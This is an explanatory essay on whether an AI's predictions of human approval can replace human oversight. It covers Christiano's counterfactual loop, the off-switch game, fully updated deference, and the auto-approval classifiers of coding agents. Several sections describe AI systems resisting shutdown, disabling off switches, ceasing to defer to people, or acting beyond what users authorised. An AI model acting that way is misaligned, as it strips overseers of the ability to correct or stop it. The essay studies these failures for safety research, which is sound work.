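Flagrant errors have at least three sources, and the invoice with the thief's account could fall victim to any of them.

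Suppose the assistant sees only the invoice. It thinks the new account is nine times as likely to belong to the supplier as to a thief, so it uses the earlier probabilities to put the chance of approval at about 88 percent. But the owner had lunch with the supplier that day and knows he hasn't changed banks. The assistant may understand her rule perfectly and still make an error she finds ridiculous.

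*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes this situation formally. A human expert observes two sets of features, X and U, while the algorithm has only X. The algorithm's best forecast is P(Y = 1 | X), an average over the values U might have. For the tenth barrel, X is the run of nine red answers and U is the color of the balls inside. The forecast from X is 10/11, while the right forecast given both X and U is 0 or 1.

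*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) turns the idea into a test. It finds cases that an algorithm can't tell apart and checks whether a person's judgment helps predict their outcomes. If it does, the person is using information that the algorithm lacks. A firm could take invoices that look identical to its assistant and check whether the bookkeeper's hunches predict which ones the owner refuses.

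A person can pass this test and still be the worse predictor overall. The bookkeeper might misjudge many routine invoices yet be the only one in the office to notice the odd tone of the supplier's email. Alur and colleagues found that algorithms often beat people on average, but human judgment improved predictions for particular cases, which could be identified in advance.

More invoices of the same kind would not fix this error. The assistant could use them to estimate more exactly how often new accounts belong to thieves, but not to determine whose account this one is. More intelligence helps only if the invoice contains a clue, such as a bank in a country where the supplier has never worked. If an honest invoice and a fraudulent one look the same in every detail, the assistant has to get the missing fact elsewhere, for instance by phoning the supplier.

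### A hypothesis it never considered

Suppose the assistant now has a tool that looks up who owns an account, and the tool shows that the new account belongs to a stranger. If every rule the assistant considers concerns only the format, the amount and the supplier's name, none of them uses this decisive fact, so the assistant forecasts approval with great confidence.

Bayesian updating can't repair this, because a rule the learner never considered has a prior of zero, and no evidence can raise it. When the owner refuses the payment, the assistant will treat the refusal as a mistake or shift probability to another wrong rule that fits, such as "refuse this supplier on Fridays".

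Realizability is the assumption that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski notes that without it, a Bayesian's beliefs may keep swinging from one hypothesis to another indefinitely as evidence comes in. More data can then show that something is wrong without showing what. Greater intelligence is more likely to help with a missing hypothesis than with a missing fact, because a learner that can invent new rules may well think of asking who owns the account.

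### A prior that differs from people's

Suppose, finally, that the assistant can see who owns the account and has considered the owner's rule, but its prior makes the format-and-amount rule ten times as probable. The 220 decisions leave that ratio unchanged. When a thief's normal-looking invoice arrives, the assistant puts the chance of approval at 10/11, the same figure as for the tenth barrel.

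More decisions like the 220 would not help, but a couple about thieves' invoices would. Suppose the owner answers wrongly one time in ten. The odds start at 10 to 1 against her rule, move to about even after she refuses one such invoice, and reach roughly 8 to 1 in its favor after she refuses two. A little data is therefore enough to correct this error, but it has to come from cases where the rules disagree, and somebody has to face those cases before the assistant has learned from them.

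How much intelligence would help is less clear. A more intelligent learner with the same prior and evidence would calculate 10/11 faster. But people's reasons for paying their bills are facts about the world, so a system that knows more about people can start from a better prior. Much of language models' advantage comes from this. The advantage disappears when the rest of what is known about a person does not imply the answer, as with the owner and the joiner's family.

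As an AI becomes more intelligent, it can also lose uncertainty that led it to heed people's objections. *Goodhart's Curse*, an essay by Yudkowsky, describes an AI whose designers have defined human values, slightly wrongly, in terms of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats objections as evidence about those values, so it takes account of a warning not to kill the cat. Later it scans a brain and learns everything the definition refers to, but the definition is still wrong. It concludes that people should be given heroin, as the definition implies, and it no longer learns anything from people shouting "stop".

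### Guarantees on average and guarantees case by case

An obvious response is to go beyond calibration and train the predictor until it is reliable on each case. Statisticians have studied how far this is possible, mostly through prediction sets, which are ranges of answers that should contain the true one with a stated probability.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who tells a patient that a drug will lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 points. A method called split conformal prediction can produce ranges like this with a guaranteed minimum chance of being correct. It fits a model to some of the past patients and measures the model's errors on the others. If there are 99 others, the range for a new patient is the model's prediction plus or minus the 95th smallest error. The new patient's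 error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95 percent chance of falling within the range. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, as long as the new patient comes from the same population as the rest.

However, the guarantee holds only on average across patients. Barber and colleagues point out that the doctor's statements could be right 95 percent of the time overall but never right for patients under 25. These young patients are like the new accounts in the invoice example.

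Each patient wants a 95 percent chance of a correct statement for someone exactly like them. Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. The ranges would have to be infinitely wide on average, except for types of patient common enough to recur exactly. As in Goodman's riddle, the data can't rule out an abrupt change at this patient, however many others the doctor has seen. For approvals, the equivalent of an infinitely wide range is the useless prediction "she will either approve or refuse".

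Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker guarantee, which covers every group that makes up at least a certain share of the population. A crude way to meet it is to require much higher reliability overall. Suppose new accounts are 5 percent of invoices and the owner wants 95 percent reliability within any group of that size. If the assistant's sets are wrong on at most 0.25 percent of all invoices, they will be wrong on at most 5 percent of new-account invoices, even if every error falls there. But sets that reliable will usually be too wide to help, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better without assumptions.

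If somebody names the groups in advance, a method can measure its errors separately within each group and widen its ranges where the errors are large. Barber and colleagues show that this works well when the collection of groups has a low VC dimension (the measure of flexibility from the earlier counting of rules) compared with the amount of data. An accountant who knew about invoice fraud could make "changed accounts" one of the groups. But the guarantee needs past cases from the group, and the owner's record has none. The method also leaves a person to solve the original problem of deciding which categories matter.

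People's yes-or-no judgments are noisy, so an estimate of the true probability of approval should come with a range. Barber proved that without assumptions, a range that reliably contains this probability can't keep narrowing as data accumulates if no case ever repeats exactly. Suppose the owner would approve any invoice with a probability of 90 percent. By Barber's formula, a range with 95 percent reliability would have to cover, on average, at least three quarters of the scale from 0 to 1. If the probability were 50 percent, it would have to cover 95 percent of the scale. Both figures hold however many decisions are collected.

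These limits still stand. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes them as fundamental and cites similar results about averages and medians.

The theorems are easy to overstate, though, because they concern guarantees that hold for every possible pattern in the data, including patterns as perverse as the progus rule, and nobody needs protection from all of those. If similar cases tend to get similar verdicts, some methods become reliable case by case as data grows. So a predictor may be excellent on individual cases, but its developers can't prove this from the past judgments alone. They also have to assume something about which cases are similar, and a flagrant error is often the first sign that the assumption was wrong.

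### Choosing the action with the highest forecast

So far the assistant has only judged invoices that other people sent. Suppose it also draws up its own plans, predicts how strongly the owner would approve of each, and carries out the one with the highest score. Calibration on ordinary plans then offers much less protection, because the plan it chooses is not an ordinary one.

Smith and Winkler (2006) explain why in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and the estimate of each has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, but whoever picks the option with the highest estimate will tend to pick one that was overestimated, and on average will find it worth 0.85 less than expected. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, this average shortfall grows to about 2 with 30 options.

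The curse is weaker when some options really are better than others. The table gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced, all measured in standard deviations of the error. Smith and Winkler (2007) published these figures to correct a mistake in their original paper that made the disappointment look much smaller than it is.

| Gap between neighboring options | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
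|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Novel plans make the problem worse because a learner's estimates of them are usually less precise. *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates are typically off by $2. The other five would each lose $20, but their estimates are typically off by $100. At least one of the bad actions will usually look far better than any of the good ones, and an agent that trusts its estimates will choose a bad action about nine times in ten. If the first five are familiar ways to run the firm and the rest are schemes nobody has tried, the assistant will usually choose an untried scheme.

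Selection has large effects in practice. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, describe an analysis of drug-discovery data with prediction sets that should have been wrong 1 percent of the time. The sets were wrong for more than 30 percent of the compounds they marked as active, which are the ones a chemist would want to pursue. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also warns that reliability can fall far below the stated rate for cases chosen because their predicted value is high.

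Jin and Ren also offer a remedy, which is to measure uncertainty using only the past cases that would have been selected in the same way as the new one. The assistant would check its record only on the plans that would have come top of its list. This restores the guarantee exactly for a wide range of known selection rules. The guarantee still depends on the new case coming from the same source as the old ones, so the method helps much less with a plan that the assistant has invented.

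### How a Bayesian escapes, and when

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is Bayesian. The agent starts with a prior for the true values of its options, treats each estimate as noisy evidence, and ranks the options by their posterior averages. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves and the prior's average is zero, the corrected value is

corrected value = estimate × (prior variance) / (prior variance + error variance)

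Suppose the agent in the ten-action example expects true values to be around zero, give or take $20. A familiar action with an estimate of $12 and an error of $2 keeps nearly all its value, because 400/404 is about 0.99. A wild scheme with an estimate of $100 and an error of $100 shrinks to about $4, because 400/10,400 is about 0.04, so the agent picks the familiar action.

The correction still holds after the agent picks the option with the highest corrected value. The original estimates are right on average given the true values, which the agent doesn't know, whereas the corrected values are right on average given the estimates themselves. Picking the highest corrected value uses no information beyond those estimates, so it introduces no bias.

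When all the errors are equally large and the prior is the same for every option, the correction lowers expectations without changing the ranking. It changes the decision when some estimates are much less certain than others, as they are when familiar plans compete with novel ones.

All of this depends on having the right prior. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, who work on online experiments at Meta, note in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) that Bayesian results are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so under selection. They propose a correction that depends less on the prior. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction also depends on its purpose, because estimating the selected option accurately may require a different method from minimizing regret.

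The worry is more serious for a system that searches widely. *Goodhart's Curse* argues that if the prior or the error estimates contain a large flaw anywhere, a search over enough possibilities will tend to find it. *AISC team report* adds that the best-looking actions usually lie far from the ones designers have data about, so the agent relies most on its prior where nobody has been able to check it. Demski argues that calibration deals with ordinary disappointment, since a calibrated learner can't go on accepting estimates that have often proved too high, but that it offers little assurance about extreme values the learner has rarely met.

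Spreading belief over several hypotheses does not always help either. Suppose the agent gives the owner's real values a probability of 40 percent and divides the rest among plausible rivals. A plan that scores −100 by her values and +100 by all the others averages +20, so it beats doing nothing. Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticizing, replies that this ignores how people value things. If losing something essential counts as −1,000, the plan averages −340 and the agent rejects it. The reply is good if the agent knows which losses are essential, but that is one of the things it has to learn.

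Optimized choices can still turn out well despite the curse. According to *Goodhart's Curse*, when true value and estimate rise together in a simple bell-curve pattern, picking the highest estimate is still the best strategy and will probably get a very good result, though not as good as estimated. The danger is greatest when the highest scores come from cases where the score no longer matches the person's approval, as with the chatbots that earned high scores by refusing to discuss yogurt.

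### A remark made once in a hundred rounds

A predictor can also fail without making any single error that stands out. Yudkowsky's example is an important remark that a person would make in about 1 round of instructions out of 100. In any given round the likeliest prediction is that they won't make it, and a system that predicts this will be right 99 percent of the time. If the system always acts on the likeliest prediction, the remark never appears. If the rounds are independent, the probability that a real person makes it at least once in 100 rounds is

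1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or about 63 percent. If the remark is "Has anyone checked where this money is going?", its absence could be very expensive.

The forecasts may be perfectly calibrated, since 1 percent is the correct probability in every round. The mistake is replacing each forecast with its most likely outcome. A system could instead draw its simulated answers at random according to the forecast probabilities, so that the remark turns up in 1 percent of rounds, as it does with a real person. But small errors in the forecast then matter a great deal. If the system puts the probability at 0.2 percent instead of 1 percent, few tests would detect the difference, yet the chance of the remark appearing within 100 rounds falls from 63 to 18 percent.

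Yudkowsky gives a similar example with ten safety checks, each from a different angle, where a person has a 30 percent chance of catching a problem at each check. Predicting the most likely outcome at each check gives ten misses, but a real person would catch the problem at least once in 97 percent of cases if the chances were independent. He doubts that this exact case would arise, because the checks that people miss tend to be correlated. Correlation also matters for the remark. If 1 person in 100 makes it constantly and the others never do, the chance that a randomly chosen person ever makes it is only 1 percent, however many rounds there are.

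He also anticipates the objection that someone who has gone 99 rounds without raising an important point will probably raise it in the 100th, so a prediction that omits it there would be a large and detectable error. He answers that a system with only partial coverage of human behavior might well make that error, and that there may be no final round, only a gradual decline over a million simulated ones.

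Suppose a cleaning firm's weekly bill rises by 1 percent every week. After 100 increases, it is 2.7 times the original amount. In any one week the owner would probably pay without comment, but each week she is a little more likely to look at the total and question it. An assistant that considers the whole history could predict this, but one that compares each bill only with the last will never expect her to question the bill.

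## Whether predicted approval can replace the human

The owner could prevent such errors by checking every bill herself, but then the assistant would save her little work. Christiano proposes a compromise in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, where the system consults a person about a tiny random share of its decisions and otherwise does what it predicts the person would have told it to do.

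### How the counterfactual loop works

Each time the system needs an answer, it flips a coin that comes up heads, say, 0.001 percent of the time. If it lands heads, the system sends a person the relevant context, and they can reply long after the decision. Otherwise it asks nobody. In both cases, it predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads and acts on that prediction. The system can't predict the coin, so any decision might be the one in 100,000 that somebody reviews.

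Christiano's main reason is that people are slow and their time is expensive. At this rate, though, one person could oversee thousands of machines, and none would have to wait. The need has grown since he wrote. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, warn that coding systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly check.

A reviewer who checks only a few decisions a day can also spend an hour on a choice that the machine made in a second. Christiano suggests that a group, or even a whole democracy, could review decisions this way too. A system that predicts such careful answers might do better than a person who answers on the spot. The owner would approve the thief's invoice late on a Friday, but she probably wouldn't if she had an hour to look into it.

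But she would use the hour to phone the supplier, and the assistant can't predict what they would tell her. It would do better to phone them itself.

Christiano would keep some consultations because people who never review anything forget how, and because the predictor needs some real answers to learn from. A capable system may need only a few, just as someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" will expect objections to any plan that involves dropping the boxes, without ever having seen a box dropped. A weaker system has to ask more often, though it can share the answers with similar systems. Sharing would matter a great deal to the owner, whose firm gets only a few hundred invoices a year. If the system asked her about 0.001 percent of them, she would wait about three centuries for her first question. But the system won't learn from other people's answers that she likes to pay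 one-person businesses first.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

A summary of Christiano's research grant, the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), names the main safety problem, which is that the system might cause harm by predicting the person wrongly. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about how serious this is in their 2015 discussion, which appears under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*. Christiano starts with a system that is safe when it gets real answers from people. He then imagines a version that replaces nearly all the answers with predictions, and makes two claims about it:

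- **Weak claim:** the predicting version will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original would have failed too.
- **Strong claim:** if the person behaves sensibly, the predicting version will fail catastrophically only if it makes a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong or the original would have failed too.

The weak claim seems almost logically necessary, because both versions do the same things as long as every prediction matches the answer the person would have given. Yudkowsky mostly accepts the claim but points out that it assumes nothing else changes when predictions replace answers.

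Asking a person may change her, because she remembers the questions she has answered. If the system predicts her answers to 99 questions instead, she has no such memories. If the owner had approved each of the cleaning firm's increases herself, she might remember how small the bill used to be. If the assistant approved them for her and the coin then comes up heads, she will see a bill that is 1 percent higher than last week's and probably approve it. The assistant's prediction would be accurate, but she would be worse off than if it had asked her every week.

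Replacing the person with a predictor may also change which plans the system proposes. A system that has to show each plan to a person can try only a few, whereas one that consults a predictor can try millions. If it picks the plan with the highest predicted approval, it may find one that the person really would approve, but only because she misjudged it. The original system would also have failed if it had shown her that plan, but it might never have found it.

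Even where the weak claim holds, it is useful only if the predictions are accurate. Christiano hopes that very powerful systems will predict people accurately in the situations that actually arise. Yudkowsky expects that most systems worth building will predict people inaccurately at the most critical moments, or at least that nobody will be able to know that they won't.

The strong claim would be more reassuring, because developers ought to be able to prevent predictions that are obviously and badly wrong. Whether the claim is true depends on who has to find the errors obvious. It is false by a statistician's standard, since the AI that predicted "red" at the tenth barrel made a sensible forecast from its log. The claim is more plausible if the errors only have to be obvious to the person looking into the barrel, but then developers can't confirm that a predictor is safe by checking that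 its forecasts are reasonable.

The remark that a person makes once in a hundred rounds is a problem by either standard, since leaving it out of any one round isn't obviously wrong. Christiano adds an exception, which is that an AI might predict bizarre answers because it believes it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the person. He sets this possibility aside for the purposes of the argument.

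### Why mistaken predictions might be tolerable

Christiano expects predictors to make mistakes, but he doesn't think most of those mistakes would be malign. He fears an AI that skillfully pursues goals nobody wants. An AI that is trying to do what people want, but is sometimes wrong about what that is, will do some regrettable things for a while, just as it will make other errors in its work.

He also thinks that a crude model of people is enough to avoid the worst errors. A system doesn't need a subtle understanding of human values to predict that its user won't give an order that leads to the user's death. It should be nearly as easy to predict that people don't want to lose control of their machines. Delphi's verdict on genocide that creates jobs shows that a weak predictor can miss very obvious judgments. But Delphi was an early system, and current language models reliably predict that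 people object to genocide.

"For a while" is only right if somebody notices the mistake. If the assistant pays a thief, the supplier will eventually complain, but perhaps nobody will ever complain about the cleaning bill. Some losses, such as the widow's diamond, are also permanent.

For predictions that are merely uncertain, Christiano suggests a classifier that flags any instruction with at least a 1 percent chance of provoking a vigorous objection. This works well for the ten barrels. After nine red barrels, Laplace's rule gives the tenth a 1/11 chance, or about 9 percent, of holding some other color, so the classifier would flag it. But after *n* red barrels the chance is 1/(*n* + 2), which falls below 1 percent at *n* = 99, and from then on the classifier would let a white barrel through. It also can't flag an objection whose cause the predictor has never considered, and Christiano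 accepts that it may fail if something selects plans for getting past it.

His last argument is that always asking people will become impractical. If people have to make every medium-term and long-term decision, they will need AI advisers, and these advisers will have decisions of their own to refer to people. If each question leads to ten more, a single decision produces 100,000 questions at the fifth level. A system that always asks would then be at a hopeless disadvantage against one that predicts what people would approve.

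### Limited tasks and settings that competence does not fix

Yudkowsky replies that some things are much easier to get right than a full prediction of people. His example is an AI that makes a burrito. It needs to know what a burrito is, avoid unnecessary side effects, and report any large effects it expects so that a person can check them. It doesn't need to predict what people would think, on reflection, about the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society. It will sometimes ask about things that don't matter, but that's acceptable because it isn't relying on its own idea of what people would consider harmful.

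Limiting side effects is not easy either. Yudkowsky warns that a system that does this naively could rearrange the whole universe to minimize its measured impact. Christiano doubts that the limited task is easier, because he doesn't see how a system could carry out instructions well unless it could predict the user about as well as his own proposal requires.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether an AI better than humans at everything, including predicting humans, would have any reason to consult them. Christiano thinks it wouldn't. Yudkowsky thinks it would, because people may have better settings on what he calls reflectively consistent degrees of freedom. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* defines one of these as a property with several possible values, any of which an AI would choose to keep if it had it. The standard example is a goal. If someone offered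 Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die. An AI that wants paperclips would likewise refuse a change that would make it want something else.

An AI that misunderstands general relativity will probably correct the mistake as it gets smarter, because the mistake makes it worse at predicting the world. It has no such reason to correct its goals, its decision theory (its method of turning beliefs and goals into choices), or its prior. A learner that strongly favors the progus rule will expect that rule to make the best predictions, so it will give the same prior to any successor it designs.

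Christiano agrees that these settings don't fix themselves, but thinks a system could defer to people about them, as it would about values. It could adopt the prior and decision theory that people would endorse on reflection.

Yudkowsky worries that this only moves the problem into the predictor. A system that learns from people's approvals might conclude that they approve of whatever has the greatest expected benefit, adding up the effects on everyone. This rule could fit a great many ordinary approvals. Then an email arrives whose sender threatens to torture a trillion trillion people unless the firm pays him $500. If the threat has even a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, the expected number of victims is a trillion, so the rule says to pay. The owner would delete the email. (Philosophers call this type of case Pascal's mugging.)

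Current language models would also delete it because people have written a lot about scams, so the example is less worrying than it once was. But the expected-benefit rule has the same flaw as the format-and-amount rule, and a more intelligent system that had adopted the expected-benefit rule would only apply it more consistently.

### When an uncertain machine has a reason to ask

So far the designers have decided whether the system asks. A capable agent might make that decision itself, and some researchers have looked for conditions under which it would choose to ask. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyze a robot with three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot wants what is best for the person but doesn't know U.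 If the person allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, then

value of asking = P(U > 0) × (average of U when U > 0)

Acting at once brings both the good and the bad outcomes, while asking keeps the good ones and replaces the bad ones with 0. So asking is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant called Rob could book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking it without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice will say yes, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

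This result needs a person who rarely makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they show that

advantage of asking = σ² × s − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot)

where s is how quickly, on average, the person's chance of saying yes rises as U rises. The robot has more reason to ask when it is less certain and when the person's answers follow U closely. It has less reason when it already expects the action to be very good or very bad. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for several models of imperfect people, and finds that a robot which isn't uncertain will disable its switch. Designers can't just make the robot as uncertain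 as possible, however, because it would then have no idea which actions to propose.

Neth shows how few mistakes it takes to remove the reason to ask. This time Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, so booking it is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 if her answers are always right. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth

40.5 − 41ε

so Rob will book without asking if ε is above about 1.2 percent. People are probably less reliable than that. In the kidney study, they changed their answers to the same question at least 6 percent of the time on average, which implies an error rate of around 3 percent if the changes were random mistakes.

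Rob's choice is reasonable if he has good grounds for thinking Alice wants the hotel. If his confidence comes from a strange prior, he will make the same choice, but it will be a bad one. Neth points out that developers would therefore still need to get the machine's prior about people right. This may be as hard as specifying what people want, which the off-switch game seemed to make unnecessary for building safe machines.

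He also questions whether the machine would always value information. The theorem behind this idea assumes an agent that maximizes expected value and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to hear evidence that could mislead it. Exact updating is often too hard to compute, so a realistic agent should have some doubt that it will update correctly.

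An agent may have reason not to ask even a perfectly rational person. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant that is about to run some code to delete files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

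| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to say yes only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the other kind. But it then sometimes runs code that the person would have stopped if they had known what it was.

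If the two could share all their information, the average would be 2, and either could make the decision. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to ask if it sees everything the person sees, and can always defer if the person sees everything it sees. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can lead the assistant to ask less. The owner and her assistant fall between these extremes, since she knows what the supplier said at lunch and it has every invoice in the log.

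### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game has only one round, and the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection.

Suppose an AI has two equally likely theories of what people want. Acting on the right theory is worth 100 and acting on the wrong one is worth 0, so acting now is worth 50 on average. If people switched the AI off, they would pursue what they really want less efficiently, and the result would be worth 60. If these were the only two options, the AI should let them switch it off. But it can do better by staying on, watching people until it knows which theory is right, and then acting, for a result worth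 100. After that, it has nothing left to learn from them and no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now.

This would be fine if one of the theories were true. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips. It is uncertain only about the color, so it asks people only for their favorite color, learns that it is red, and makes red paperclips.

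Russell replies in the same article that an AI could become certain of something so wrong only if its prior gave no weight to the truth, which should never happen. An AI with a broad prior would ask permission and act cautiously while still learning. Even if it ended up with values 0.1 percent away from the right ones, people would probably do far better than without it.

Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write down would leave the AI far from human values at that point. The article concludes that the two men disagree about whether an AI could end up with a model of human values that nobody can correct.

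The assistant that never considered who owned an account shows how this could happen, because no number of refusals would lead it to the right rule. Russell is right that a prior that included the truth would avoid the problem. But developers who were sure they had such a prior, and that the AI would learn the right values from it, would have much less need for an off switch.

### AI graders and automatic approval

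Developers have begun to replace people's judgments with predicted ones. In 2022 Anthropic trained a chatbot to be harmless using comparisons made by another model, and AI graders now do much of the rating that people once did. Researchers, including Betley and colleagues, also use AI graders to evaluate models.

Coding agents go further, because a model's prediction determines whether an action goes ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Reading files and editing the user's own project need no approval. The classifier checks riskier actions against a list of dangers and against what the user has asked for. It treats anything the user hasn't authorized as forbidden, which is the second closure principle Nichols and Gaus describe. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorize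 the agent to delete the copies on a shared server.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an example based on its use inside the company. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within set limits and needed no approval. A reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas without the reviewer it would have stopped 720 times.

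The developers' own tests give these error rates:

| | Needless stops | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, quick first check alone | 8.5% of 10,000 real actions | 6.6% of 52 real cases |
| Anthropic, with a second, more careful check | 0.4% of the same actions | 17% of the same cases |
| OpenAI | 0.9% of actions that users had approved | 9.7% of invented cases |

In the missed cases, the agent did more than the user wanted. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI invented its cases while Anthropic collected its own from employees' work. Anthropic's second check cut needless stops by a factor of about 20 but let through more than twice as many dangerous actions. Anthropic's 52 cases include only actions that somebody noticed, so they may leave out the mistakes that are hardest to see.

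Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR", referring to a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to the code. The classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. In other cases the user had approved something similar earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new action. This is the difficulty of extending past approvals to new cases, and it partly supports Yudkowsky. The classifier was better at recognizing that an action would have large or irreversible effects than at predicting whether the user would accept them.

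Christiano's argument assumes a system that is safe when real people answer, and coding agents often don't meet that condition. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these requests, while a classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but the gap is very large.

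A classifier trained to predict these testers' clicks would have approved most of the dangerous commands, and its predictions would have been accurate. Anthropic's classifier does better because it tries to judge what the user has authorized, which is closer to Christiano's idea of predicting the answer someone would give after careful thought.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker, partly because users weren't assigned to the two groups at random and another model graded the harm. If the grader and the classifier make the same mistakes about what users consent to, the comparison won't reveal them.

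Anthropic calls the classifier a clear improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully review every action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Neither company's system includes Christiano's coin. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and Codex also stops after repeated refusals. Users therefore mainly review actions the classifier refused. A random sample of approved actions would also show them some cases where the classifier was confident and wrong.

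## When to ask a person, and what that person must see

A coin that sends one decision in 100,000 to a person takes no account of what is at stake. An assistant could instead compare the cost of a mistake with the cost of an interruption, and ask the owner whenever

P(flagrant error) × cost of the error > cost of asking

Suppose that paying a thief would cost her 1,000 and that each question costs her 5, with her time valued in the same units. If the assistant puts the chance that she would object at 1/11, as Laplace's rule does for the tenth barrel, it expects to lose about 91 by paying without asking. It therefore asks, and it would ask at any probability above 0.5 percent.

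Suppose the assistant has never considered who owns an account. It might put the chance of an objection at 0.001, which makes the expected loss 1, so it pays the thief without asking. The arithmetic is correct, but the probability comes from the learner whose judgment is in question. The rule works well when the assistant knows it is missing a fact, but fails when the assistant lacks the right hypothesis or gives it almost no weight, which is when a question would help most.

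Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes the same gap in image recognition. A person checks whether a photo shows a cat only when the model's confidence is low, so its confident errors go unchecked. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) argues that models cannot detect these errors themselves, so finding them takes information from outside the model.

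The estimate of harm can go wrong in the same way. A system that used the jeweler's concept of a diamond would predict no harm from replacing the widow's stone with a perfect copy, so it would never ask her.

A partial fix is to set a minimum chance of objection, say 1 percent, for actions that are both new and hard to undo, and to use it whenever the assistant's forecast is lower. The expected loss on the new account is then at least 10, so the assistant asks. But every invoice is new in some respect, if only its date, so the assistant still has to know which respects count.

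### Noticing that more than one rule fits

In an old machine learning story, a neural network was trained to spot tanks hidden in a forest. All the photographs with tanks came from sunny days and all those without came from cloudy days, so the network learned to recognize sunshine instead. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* calls this a fable, but uses it to show that a person looking at the photographs might have noticed that they fit several concepts, such as tanks, weather and brightness, and asked which one the trainer meant. This is an inductive ambiguity, where two or more plausible rules fit the past judgments but disagree about the case at hand.

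Learners commonly query the user about borderline cases, where they are least certain, but that doesn't help here. A network that identifies tanks by brightness might generate random pixel patterns of medium brightness and query the user about whether they show tanks. The user, who doesn't know that the network is using brightness, correctly answers no each time. These answers only make the wrong rule more precise, by teaching the network that a picture of a tank must be very bright.

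The same could happen with the owner's invoices. An assistant that has learned the format-and-amount rule is least certain near its $5,000 limit, so it asks about ordinary bills for $4,950 and $5,050. The owner owes both and approves them, so the assistant raises its limit. It never asks about a thief's $900 invoice, because that amount is far below the limit.

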